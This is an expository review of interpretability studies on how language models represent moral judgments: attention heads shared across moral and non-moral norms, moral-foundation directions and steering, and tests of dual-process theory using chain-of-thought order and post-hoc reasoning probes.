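Here is an example with invented numbers. Copying head A moves the score by 0.10 on a moral pair, and the effects of all the heads add up to 0.20, so A's share is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50. On an etiquette pair, A moves the score by 0.04 and the effects of all the heads add up to 0.10, so A's share is 0.40. The ratio of the two shares is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25. The ratio of A's raw effects is 0.10 / 0.04 = 2.5, which is twice as large because the total effect of all the heads is twice as large on the moral pair.

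In the study, the researchers add up the shares of ten heads and average the total over all pairs of each kind before dividing. They then combine the ratios from the 14 models with a geometric mean, so that a ratio of 1.25 in one model and 0.80 in another would average to 1.

The ten heads in each model are those that differed most between moral and neutral pairs in the earlier search. Measuring their moral preference on the same pairs would exaggerate it, because some of the hundreds of heads will score highly on those phrases by chance, and the search selects for high scores. New pairs remove this error, but heads chosen on moral phrases may still do slightly better on other moral phrases without responding to morality as such, because each head's share of the effect varies a little between any two sets of phrases.

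To check for this, Liga and colleagues chose ten heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the pairs about other norms. With the cue word, the heads chosen on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04, and the heads chosen on other norms favoured those by 1.01. Without the cue word, the ratios were 0.99 and 1.12. The heads chosen on moral pairs had a clear advantage, 1.18 to 0.93, only when "is morally" appeared without the two opening sentences.

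### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

On the new pairs, the ten heads from the earlier search had nearly the same share for moral content as for other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the moral share to the share for other norms, pooled over the 14 models, was 1.00 (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the share was slightly smaller for moral pairs. Both intervals lie between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had chosen in advance to count as no meaningful preference. The ratio was 1.12 for prompts that had "is morally" but not the two opening sentences, and 1.08 when "socially" replaced "morally" in those prompts.

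The heads do not respond only to the cue word either. Without it, their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads. Replacing their output with its average, which removes its variation between prompts, reduced the preference for the better version by a median of 18 per cent on moral pairs and 21 per cent on pairs about other norms, compared with 23 and 28 per cent when the cue word was present.

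Liga and colleagues also tested the ten heads on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public set of everyday situations that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Removing the heads reduced the difference in score between the two classes by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads. This is good evidence that the heads matter for text the researchers did not write. The test cannot show whether the heads are specific to morality, because it had no matching scenarios about etiquette or prudence.

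These results count against a separate moral domain, at least in these heads, but they don't fit Sripada and Stich's theory neatly either. Kelly and Stich place rules that people follow out of prudence outside the norm system, whereas the heads' share for moral pairs was about the same as for each of the other standards separately, including prudence. The heads' range is even wider than that. Compared with descriptive pairs about things, such as the harvest, their share was about a fifth larger for pairs about non-moral norms. That might suggest a capacity for judging conduct. But the researchers then wrote pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the cue word, the heads' share on these was the same as on the pairs about other norms. The difference was between phrases about people and phrases about things, and neither psychological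 theory would have led anyone to look for it. (Three language models, rather than the annotators, checked the raffle pairs.)

The base and instruction-tuned models gave similar results. On the new moral pairs, the pattern of shares over all heads correlated between base and tuned versions at 0.88 to 0.96 in six of the seven families, and at 0.78 in Qwen2.5-7B. Instruction tuning therefore seems unlikely to have created this shared machinery.

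### Features that follow the word "morally"

Sparse autoencoder features gave a different result, and here the prompt endings confounded the comparison. In the earlier search, the moral pairs and the pairs about other norms all ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral pairs ended in "is typically". Between 3.9 and 18.4 times as many features separated moral from neutral pairs as separated moral from other-norm pairs. Because the endings also differed, this gap doesn't show that most of the features represent the judgment of conduct by norms.

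Liga and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.2-1B by exchanging the last words. They measured the average activation of 91 features that had separated moral from neutral prompts:

| Phrase | Ending in "typically" | Ending in "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.007 | 0.150 |
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.096 |

Changing the last word makes far more difference than changing the subject. A researcher who compared only the top right and bottom left cells, as in the original search, would attribute the whole difference to content.

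The new pairs confirmed this for all 14 sparse autoencoders in the study, which cover seven of the models. With "morally" at the end, phrases such as the one about the harvest activated the features 70 to 99 per cent as strongly as moral phrases did. Without the word, moral phrases activated them only 1 to 33 per cent as strongly as they did with it. "Ethically" produced about four fifths of the response to "morally", and "socially" about half. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" had hardly any effect, which suggests that the features respond mainly to the word at the position where the researchers measured activation.

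Many experiments use prompts that end in "morally", so a feature that is active whenever a prompt has that ending could be mistaken for a moral feature. The autoencoders also reconstruct very little of the difference between the better and worse versions in a pair, so they may miss features that follow moral content. For this reason, Liga and colleagues base their causal conclusions on the heads.

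### What is specific to moral verdicts

The models can distinguish moral matters from others despite the shared heads. Liga and colleagues gave each model five example sentences and then a phrase followed by "is a matter of". The models gave the highest probability to a word for the annotators' standard 81 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A simple classifier could also read the standard from the output of the ten heads, with a median accuracy of 83 per cent, but it did equally well on the output of ten random heads. Without that comparison, someone could have concluded that the ten heads specialise in morality, when the information is available almost anywhere.

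To test whether the information affects the verdict, the researchers estimated a direction for the moral category in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. This is the direction in the hidden state that makes words for morality more likely as the model's next word, estimated using a linear approximation of the remaining layers. Removing it, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models. Other preferences weakened less or not at all. The direction came from the category words and not from the test pairs, so the way it was found cannot explain the result. The effect is small compared with that of a single direction for good versus bad, which the researchers built from pairs about other norms. Adding that direction shifted moral, non-moral and descriptive judgments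 alike in all 14 models.

Some of what looks specific to morality may reflect the topic instead. In four Llama models, the researchers found neurons whose removal weakened moral verdicts by 5 to 9 per cent and left other verdicts almost unchanged. They then compared phrases such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which is a moral failing, and driving off without fastening your own, which is merely imprudent. Removing the neurons weakened both verdicts about equally, so the neurons seem to respond more to the danger than to the moral standard. The hidden states as a whole do distinguish such phrases, since a classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral one in 90 per cent of cases. This is compatible with *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), where directions for the moral foundations share a component that is specific to morality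 when compared with matched non-moral concepts.

### How far the finding extends

The largest model in the study has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models now in use. The pattern was the same from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect it in larger models, but separate moral machinery could develop at a scale nobody has tested in this way. The result is also less certain for individual models than for the models pooled together. With the cue word, the confidence interval lay entirely within the range of no meaningful preference for only 8 of the 14 models.

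The finding mostly concerns verdicts expressed in words like "good" and "wrong". When the researchers showed the models both versions of a pair and asked them to choose "A" or "B", only about half of the models were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets. The researchers did not test explanations or conversations.

The short phrases limit the conclusion as well. Judging "mocking a crying child" doesn't require weighing a belief against an outcome, unlike judging the case of Grace's poisoned coffee. A model might use general-purpose components to judge simple acts and still have others that matter only when intention and harm support different judgments. The ten heads also account for only about a quarter of the preference on these pairs, and the researchers cannot yet say what the heads compute.

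The study also does not test what Turiel took to be the mark of a moral judgment. It measures how much worse one act is than another, but the children Turiel studied judged both moral and conventional transgressions to be wrong. They distinguished the two by whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. A closer test of Turiel's theory would add the teacher's permission to a prompt about hitting and to one about chewing gum in class, check whether only the verdict on the gum changes, and then patch the heads to see which ones cause the permission to affect that verdict.

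## Reading moral categories from hidden states

Many people would call it wrong to copy a classmate's exam answers, to joke with competitors about your own company's bad year, or to have sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it. Moral Foundations Theory classifies these acts as violations of the fairness, loyalty and sanctity foundations, respectively. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives all three as examples from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that psychologists wrote so that each violates one foundation. A model could label all three acts as wrong without distinguishing between kinds of wrong. If it does distinguish them, its hidden states should differ consistently between foundations.

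In earlier work, Schramowski and colleagues (2022) described a single "moral direction" in a language model, along which phrases are ordered from wrong to right roughly as people judge them. Looking for several moral foundations requires a direction for each.

### From example sentences to a score

The usual method is a difference in means, the same subtraction of averages that can supply a direction for steering. For care, the researcher computes *d* and then rescales it to length 1:

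*d* = mean *h* (care vignettes) − mean *h* (comparison vignettes)

*v* = *d* / length of *d*

Any new text then gets a projection score, which measures how far its hidden state *h* lies along *v*:

*s* = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + *v*₃*h*₃ + …

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two care vignettes have the hidden states (5, 6) and (7, 4), which average (6, 5), and two comparison vignettes have (2, 2) and (4, 0), which average (3, 1). The difference *d* is (3, 4). Dividing *d* by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A new text with hidden state (4, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and one with (5, 0) scores 3.0, so the first lies further in the care direction. A text with (8, 2) also scores 6.4, because differences at right angles to *v* don't affect the score.

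This method involves no fitting, but like a trained probe it can pick up a simpler property that coincides with the label, such as a mention of injuries.

### Five foundations in 14 models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues applied this method to seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They used GPT-5 mini to expand the vignettes to more than 200 per foundation, and human experts reviewed the new ones. Thirty-nine people then rated a mixture of old and new vignettes for wrongness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the two sets had similar averages, 3.45 and 3.31.

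The comparison vignettes describe breaches of social norms, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. Yu and colleagues base this control on Turiel's distinction between morality and convention, but it is milder than Turiel's own examples, such as breaking a rule by wearing pyjamas to school. Most people would probably see nothing wrong with keeping an old phone. Each direction may therefore partly reflect how bad an act is, whichever foundation it violates. Yu and colleagues checked the wording with an automatic sentiment score, which on average rated the loyalty violations more positive than the breaches of social norms (0.21 against 0.01) and the authority violations more negative (−0.19). This makes it unlikely that the directions reflect only negative wording. But a score that rates loyalty violations as positive can't be measuring how bad they are, so the check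 does not rule out that the directions partly reflect badness.

The main test used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Yu and colleagues kept posts with a single, high-confidence label and used none of them to build the directions. This is a demanding test, since a rambling post looks very little like a one-sentence vignette. For each foundation they compared the projection scores of posts about it with those of non-moral posts:

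separation = distance between the two sets of scores / spread of scores within a set

The distance is the average amount by which the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. If the two sets have the same shape, this is the difference between their averages. Dividing by the spread matters because hidden states tend to get longer in later layers, which increases all the distances. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only two models, reported distances without this division. They rose sharply in the last few layers, and the paper concluded that moral foundations "crystallize" there. The later version warns against this interpretation.

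In the base models the separations ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the two curves overlap by about 94 per cent at a separation of 0.16 and about 72 per cent at 0.71. Authority had the highest median separation. In the median base model, a randomly chosen post about authority outscored a randomly chosen non-moral post 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For loyalty, which had the lowest median separation, the figure was 56 per cent. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers report each separation at the layer where it was largest. In some layers, moral posts scored lower than non-moral ones, as posts about fairness and sanctity did near the end of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

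Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. It increased the largest separations in the Llama and Mistral models, but mostly reduced or barely changed them in the Qwen2.5 models. It also made reversals less common in Llama. Larger models were not reliably better either, since Qwen2.5-7B had no reversals and the larger Qwen2.5 models had many. Because every base model separated the posts to some degree, the information must come at least partly from ordinary text.

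Yu and colleagues also measured how far apart the foundations are. Moral Foundations Theory groups care and fairness as concerns about individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind groups together. The foundations were arranged differently in the 14 models. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all of them, but sanctity was separate from all the other foundations in 12, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12.

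The models' arrangement of moral concerns partly resembles how people answer questionnaires. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, give correlations for 1,282 Norwegians. People who endorsed loyalty tended to endorse authority too (0.67), but endorsing fairness was almost unrelated to endorsing authority (0.08). Sanctity correlated with loyalty and authority (0.64 and 0.65), whereas the models set it apart. The comparison is loose, because two concerns can appear in similar texts without the same people caring about both. Yu and colleagues say the models' arrangement does not directly test the theory as an account of people. They attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority in the models to training that rewards compliance.

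### What the features respond to

To find out what the directions consist of, Yu and colleagues looked for sparse autoencoder features with similar directions. At every fourth layer of four models, they took the ten features closest to each foundation's direction, collected the web passages that activated them most, and had GPT-5.1 describe the pattern. Five people who knew the theory checked the features that GPT-5.1 had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8 per cent.

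The features revealed distinctions that nobody had labelled. In one Llama model, separate features near the care direction respond to physical suffering and to emotional distress. But many of the feature descriptions concern a topic more than a moral violation. One feature assigned to authority responds to company organisation charts and another to job titles such as "assistant professor", while a feature assigned to fairness responds to discussions of the strength of evidence from medical studies. A direction made up of such features could separate posts about bosses and governments from other posts without representing disobedience. No feature received a confident loyalty label, which the researchers attribute to having sampled only 50,000 documents.

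### What six probes have in common

Probe accuracy suggests a much sharper division than the Reddit scores do. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of six foundations, including liberty, on OLMo base models with up to 7 billion parameters. The training data for each probe were 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, grammar and topic. In the two models the paper examines most closely, all six probes reached 100 per cent accuracy at some layer.

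This evidence is limited in several ways. Each test set had only 16 sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 per cent. In the smallest model the probes already scored at least 94 per cent at the first layer, which suggests that individual words provide much of the signal. The probes' task was also easier than telling the foundations apart, which is what matters here. A care probe only has to tell sentences about care from neutral ones, and a single detector of moral content could do that for all six foundations. The results do pass one check that some probing studies fail, because probes on the same model before any training averaged 51 per cent, no better than chance.

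Reblitz-Richardson therefore compares the directions that the probes learned, using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the smallest model, the average cosine between foundations was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, so the probes had not all learned the same direction. They still had more in common than six non-moral probes, which were built the same way for properties such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment. The non-moral probes had an average cosine of only 0.013.

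The moral directions may share moral content, or they may share emotion, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson identifies a control that would settle this, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral partners, but did not run it. The size of the shared component also depends on the comparison sentences. When the non-moral probes all used the same set of neutral sentences, their average cosine similarity rose to 0.53, twice that of the moral directions.

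The six directions do not show that the model itself sorts moral text by foundation. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the hidden states by similarity, without using the labels, the match between the groups and the foundations was at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The theory's two larger clusters did not show up either, but that test could not have reached statistical significance with any data, because six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways. The most common pairing was care with sanctity, which is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that sanctity was isolated.

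Dilemmas hint at how the categories combine. For sentences in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, about 12 per cent of the probe's direction (measured by squared length) lay in the plane of the two foundations involved, compared with about 4 per cent for unrelated pairs of foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the rest represents the conflict itself, but notes that the dilemmas, unlike the other sentences, read like small stories.

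### Several foundations or one kind of harm

In the earlier version of their paper, Yu and colleagues concluded that their results support moral pluralism, the view that morality consists of several distinct concerns, over the view that it comes down to harm. Nobody gave the models labels for the foundations during training, yet directions built from artificial vignettes carried over to posts by ordinary people. If a model had only a single scale from harmless to harmful, the directions for all five foundations should coincide. Surveys and brain scans of people also favor pluralism, since they generally find overlapping but distinguishable concerns.

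The main rival is the theory of dyadic morality, developed by the psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, restates it in mathematical form. People compare every moral case with one template, in which an intentional agent harms a vulnerable victim. As a first approximation,

wrongness depends on (the agent's intention) × (the victim's vulnerability) × (how far the agent caused the harm)

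If any factor is zero, the act is not wrong, which is why smashing a rock seems harmless. People disagree because they perceive intentions, victims and harms differently. When an act has no obvious victim, they supply one, such as society. Someone who condemns the man with the frozen chicken might be thinking of damage to his character or of the guests who will eat the dinner.

Separate directions are unsurprising under dyadic morality. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) quotes Schein and Gray's description of morality as "cognitive unity in the variety of perceived harm". To apply the dyadic template, a model would still have to represent who the victim is and what kind of harm they suffer, and both differ between mocking an amputee and betraying a team. The results count against a model that reduces every wrong to one number, but dyadic morality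 does not require that.

Labels chosen in advance also make some separation almost inevitable. If a researcher sorted the same vignettes by location, the difference in means would produce a school direction and a restaurant direction. These would probably pick out new posts about schools and restaurants, but that would not show that morality has a school foundation. High scores are also easy to reach, since the non-moral probes scored 100 per cent too, on tense and grammaticality among other things. Yu and colleagues also instructed GPT-5 mini to leave authority roles, group rivalries, family and close friends out of the vignettes about emotional harm. That is a sensible way to isolate one foundation, but a direction for care against authority could then largely reflect whether a parent or boss is present.

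The angles between directions are better evidence than separation from a neutral baseline, because even a single scale of harm would separate every foundation from neutral sentences. But a wide angle is informative only if two estimates of the same foundation agree. Reblitz-Richardson estimated each foundation's direction a second time from 30 of the original vignettes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the two directions for care had a cosine of 0.19, and the two for authority 0.07. Directions for different foundations were more alike than this when they came from the same set of sentences, with average cosines of about 0.4 or more. Part of this gap is an artefact, because five vignettes per foundation give a noisy estimate and a shared neutral baseline makes directions from one set look more alike. All six cosines between the paired estimates were positive, so there is some agreement, but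 a direction labelled "care" still seems to depend heavily on the sentences used to estimate it.

Categories that are distinct in the hidden state could still feed into a common verdict, much as the same attention heads affect verdicts on cruelty and on bad manners. A test of the two theories would therefore have to involve verdicts. A researcher could ask people how harmful each act in the vignettes seems, find the direction in the hidden state that tracks their ratings, and remove it. Dyadic morality predicts that the model would then condemn both the man with the chicken and the boy who mocks an amputee much less. Moral Foundations Theory predicts a large drop in condemnation for the boy and a smaller one for the man.

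### Moving the answers to a questionnaire

Yu and colleagues did test whether the directions affect what a model says, by steering it while it answered a moral questionnaire. For each item they took the model's probabilities for the answers 1 to 5 and computed the expected rating:

rating = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + 3 × *p*(3) + 4 × *p*(4) + 5 × *p*(5)

The researchers added each foundation's direction to the hidden states at various strengths, positive and negative, up to a fifth of a hidden state's typical length, and measured how steeply the rating for that foundation rose with strength. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 0.239 for care but only 0.041 for authority, the foundation that was easiest to read in the base models. Directions built from ten sparse autoencoder features each produced steeper slopes, 0.523 for care and 0.234 for authority. At full strength,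 however, they lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the original directions.

Ratings rose steadily with steering strength for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. This result is less impressive because the researchers searched all the layers for the one with the steepest reliable rise on the same questionnaire. Small changes to a hidden state tend to have proportional effects, so with dozens of layers to choose from, even a random direction might often produce a rise in one of them. Running the same search with random directions would show how often. The researchers also scored only the foundation that matched the direction, so steering towards care could have raised the ratings for loyalty and sanctity just as much.

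That possibility is realistic. Andersen and Dichas steered models on a Norwegian moral questionnaire and found that the intervention flattened the whole profile instead of moving single foundations. Their method was cruder, using a direction from a single pair of prompts and one fixed layer, so the result does not refute Yu and colleagues. Their study also exposed a weakness of expected ratings. A model that spreads its probability evenly over five answers, whatever the question, gets a 3, the same as one that puts nearly all its probability on the middle answer. Three of the six models failed a check based on two items with obvious answers, although their average scores looked close to human ones. A fourth passed 99 per cent of the time with the normal scale but only 30 per cent with the scale reversed, as if it were choosing digits regardless of their meaning. Such confusion can't fully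 explain Yu and colleagues' results, because reversing their steering direction also reversed the effect.

Their best evidence of a broader change comes from a second experiment. Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models along the direction from authority to care and gave them a questionnaire about general values, based on a different theory. The answers should have shifted towards concern for others and away from tradition and conformity, and they did in 76 per cent of the 84 comparisons. These comparisons overlap, because some of the scores are averages of others. The models also varied widely, with four matching every prediction and one matching none. One prediction, about political views, held only in those four.

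Both experiments measure answers to questionnaires, which may be a poor guide to how a model judges particular cases. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared 17 models' scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with the advice the models gave on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. The scores did not predict the advice, although a model that scores high on authority should tend to advise against defying it. Questionnaire answers are also easy to change without steering. In Andersen and Dichas's study, adding a short description of a typical Norwegian respondent to the prompt brought the attentive models 44 to 77 per cent closer to the Norwegian average. A steered model might likewise be answering as a different sort of person would. A better test would be to steer a model towards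 loyalty, then ask it to judge new betrayals, thefts and insults, and see whether it judges only the betrayals more harshly.

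## Testing for two competing processes

While moral foundations describe what a verdict is about, dual-process theory describes how a person reaches it, through an automatic emotional response and controlled reasoning that can favour different answers. We need to know which parts of the theory are essential before we can say what would count as these two processes in a language model. Psychologists disagree about how much of the theory the evidence still supports.

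### The switch and the footbridge

Most people think it is acceptable to hit a switch that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Most reject pushing a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, even though this also kills one person and saves five. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001) proposed that the thought of pushing someone to their death provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this is why people judge the two cases differently.

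Greene and four colleagues tested this in two experiments, each with nine participants who judged 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner. Some dilemmas were "personal", like the footbridge. Others were moral but "impersonal", like the switch or keeping the money from a lost wallet, and the rest were non-moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. During the personal dilemmas, areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active, and areas linked to working memory were mostly less active. Participants also took longer to call a personal violation appropriate than to call it inappropriate, while in the other conditions the two answers took about equally long. The researchers compared this delay with the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the letters spell a different colour. Someone who approves of pushing the stranger would likewise have to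 override an automatic response.

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, then tried to disrupt the controlled process. Participants read dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen, and in one condition had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed utilitarian judgments without changing the speed of the others, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts fewer utilitarian judgments under load, but Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that the number of utilitarian judgments did not fall.

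### Two other versions of the theory

Cushman (2013) replaces the contrast between emotion and reason with a contrast between two ways of valuing an action, taken from formal models of how a system learns from rewards. One attaches a value directly to the action, based on past experience. The other works out what the action would cause:

outcome-based value = sum over possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

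Suppose each life saved counts as +1 and each death caused as −1. If both results are certain, pushing the stranger to save five people has an outcome-based value of 5 − 1 = 4. The value stored for pushing people might be −10, however many people are on the track. If the stranger would survive unhurt, the outcome-based value would rise to 5, but the stored value would still be −10, so a person who relied on it would still be reluctant to push. On this theory, both processes can involve emotion, since outcomes need values too. The theory alone doesn't explain moral judgment, because people learn to avoid many actions, such as touching a hot pan, without coming to think them immoral.

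Haidt gives reasoning a smaller role than Greene does. In Haidt's social intuitionist model, which the lecture notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* summarise, intuition produces the judgment and people mostly use their own reasoning to justify it afterwards. Their arguments can still change other people's intuitions. Greene allows that reasoning often contributes to a person's own verdict. If people had no chance to reason, Greene would therefore expect some of their verdicts to change, while Haidt would expect people to reach mostly the same verdicts but have less to say in defence of them.

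### How the evidence from people has held up

Quinlan and Cohen object to inferring how people reasoned from the answer they gave. Studies usually count sacrificing one person to save five as utilitarian reasoning, and refusing as deontological reasoning. This is valid only if people never reason in any other way, each kind of reasoning always favours the same answer, and neither ever makes a mistake. If half the participants approve of the sacrifice, half may have reasoned in each way, but it is also possible that everyone guessed, or that everyone used a single process that goes wrong half the time. Experiments that assume this classification is correct can't tell these possibilities apart, so they can't show that the two-process theory is false.

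The early findings also now look weaker. The 2001 scans compared kinds of dilemma and gave no evidence that approving and refusing involve different brain areas. A 2009 reanalysis traced the difference in response times to a few dilemmas whose proposed action almost everyone rejected. When Bago and De Neys asked people for an immediate answer and then a considered one, both answers were utilitarian in about 74 per cent of cases, and only 11 per cent changed from deontological to utilitarian. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög and colleagues, 2016) tested more than 1,400 people and found that neither time pressure nor mental load had a general effect on how often they gave utilitarian answers. Other experiments did find fewer utilitarian answers under load, and *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes the question as still debated.

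Another complaint is that nobody has specified how the processes compete. If a person answers as soon as either process finishes, the slower one has no chance to interfere. If the person waits for both, the faster one can't produce quick answers. A more detailed model could avoid these problems, but Quinlan and Cohen argue that the theory's supporters have not provided one.

No one seems to have replied directly to their critique. Greene had already conceded that utilitarian answers are not reliably slower, but still held that two distinct processes produce the two kinds of answer. The strongest support for two processes comes from patients with brain damage. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotional responses, are more willing than others to approve of pushing the stranger, while several studies have found that people with damage to the hippocampus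 are less willing. In response to the prefrontal result, Quinlan and Cohen argue that Greene changed his account of which regions matter after the data came in.

We would also expect opposite effects from a single process that weighs two considerations, if each kind of damage removed one of them. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) defend such a process in *Reply to Greene*. They gave people a repeated dilemma that set the lives of civilians against the lives of soldiers and allowed compromises, such as sacrificing some of the civilians to save more of the soldiers. They argue that a system for trading moral values against one another explains the compromises people made, and that no version of the dual-process model does.

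### Early layers against late layers

The most literal way to map the "fast" and "slow" processes onto a transformer is to equate them with early and late layers. If this mapping is right, the hidden states in early layers should favour "wrong" in the footbridge case, and later layers should sometimes reverse this. Reversals should be less common in the switch case, where the emotional response is weaker. A researcher could look for reversals by training a probe for the final verdict at every layer.

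A reversal between early and late layers would be hard to interpret, though. Early layers are still combining the words of the story, so they might favour "wrong" only because the prompt contains "push" and "kill". The later change would then show only that later layers had combined those words with the rest of the sentence. The same could happen with "The surgeon cut the patient open and saved her life", which poses no dilemma. A transformer also can't be put under time pressure, because it always runs every layer before it answers.

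The same depth also does not mean the same thing in different models. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) trained probes to identify which ethical theories a model was using at each step of its reasoning. This information was easiest to read at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and at layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B. A researcher who had decided in advance that the last third of the layers was the "controlled" part would have gotten opposite results from the two models. Greene also no longer claims that one response comes first, so even a clear reversal would not be central evidence for the current theory.

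### Answering before or after reasoning

Chain of thought is a more natural counterpart to deliberation. Each word the model writes goes back into the network as input, so a model that reasons before answering performs more computation. Greene's theory would predict more outcome-based reasoning and more utilitarian choices when the model reasons first, while Haidt's would predict that the reasoning seldom changes the choice.

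Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared the two orders on 640 vignettes in the style of the Moral Machine, each asking which of two groups a driverless car should save. The groups contain between one and five people, who may differ in age, gender, social status or fitness. In one condition the model reasoned step by step and then chose, and in the other it chose and then explained. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 categories, eight of which the researchers had classed as consequentialist (outcome-based) and eight as deontological (rule-based). The score for the reasons is

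balance = share of outcome-based reasons − share of rule-based reasons

It runs from −1, if every reason is rule-based, to +1, if every reason is outcome-based. These are the averages over all the models:

| | Choosing, then explaining | Reasoning, then choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons, all vignettes | 0.230 | 0.052 |
| Vignettes about age | 0.576 | 0.364 |
| Vignettes about gender | −0.003 | −0.143 |
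| Vignettes about social status | 0.103 | −0.042 |
| Vignettes about fitness | 0.243 | 0.028 |
| Rate of choosing the larger group | 0.641 | 0.792 |

In every kind of vignette, the reasons given before a choice were more rule-based than the explanations given after one. This looks like the reverse of Greene's prediction that deliberation increases the weight given to consequences. The difference is smaller than it sounds in the paper's summary, according to which chains of thought tend to favour deontological principles. A balance of 0.052 means that about 53 per cent of the reasons before a choice were outcome-based, compared with about 62 per cent in the explanations afterwards.

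The choices changed in the direction Greene would predict. Models that reasoned first picked the larger group 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for models that chose first. Reasoning first therefore made the models' choices more utilitarian but their stated reasons less so. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model forced to choose immediately relies more on associations it has learned about kinds of people, and then constructs an outcome-based justification. That would be close to Haidt's account of people, but it is a hypothesis about the models' internal processing, which the study didn't examine.

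Part of the puzzle comes from how the reasons were classified. "Egalitarianism", the idea that all lives have equal value, counts as rule-based, but models that gave this reason more often also tended to save the larger group more often, presumably because five equal lives outweigh one. "Save the vulnerable" is also classed as rule-based and "save the strong" as outcome-based, although a utilitarian might want to save either. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could belong to more than one theory. The pattern also conflicts with an assumption Quinlan and Cohen criticise, that each kind of reasoning always leads to the same answer.

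Another problem is that the vignettes contain little of the conflict that Greene's theory is about. Somebody dies whichever group the model saves, and neither option involves using physical force on anyone. A deontologist who thinks it wrong to push the stranger off the footbridge has no comparable objection to saving five pedestrians instead of one. When the groups were the same size, counting lives favoured neither, and the models gave more rule-based reasons. To test Greene's prediction, the researchers would have to run the same two conditions on matched footbridge and switch cases.

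Models trained to reason at length before answering fit the prediction better. Samway and colleagues compared six of them with similar models that lacked this training and were prompted to reason instead. The balance moved towards outcomes in five of the six pairs, and the rate of choosing the larger group rose in all six. In the Llama 3.1 8B pair, the balance went from −0.08 to 0.26 and the rate from 0.58 to 0.87. So the effect of "deliberation" on a model's reasons depends on whether the model was trained or only prompted to deliberate, a difference with no obvious equivalent in a person's controlled reasoning.

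### Answers that exist before the reasoning

A chain of thought is a poor counterpart of deliberation if the model's answer is already determined before it writes the first word. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested for this in five small instruction-tuned models. They recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning began, and subtracted the mean state for "no" answers from the mean state for "yes" answers to get a direction. They then measured how well this direction predicted the model's answer after reasoning.

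Three of the four tasks were not moral: spotting anachronisms, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The fourth, from a dataset called Social Chemistry, asks whether a social behaviour is acceptable. In all five models, the probe ranked a case the model would call acceptable above one it would call unacceptable more than 99 per cent of the time. On the logic task, the probe ranked pairs correctly only 69 to 88 per cent of the time. Overall, reasoning also improved accuracy most on the logic task, so the models probably worked out more of the answer while writing.

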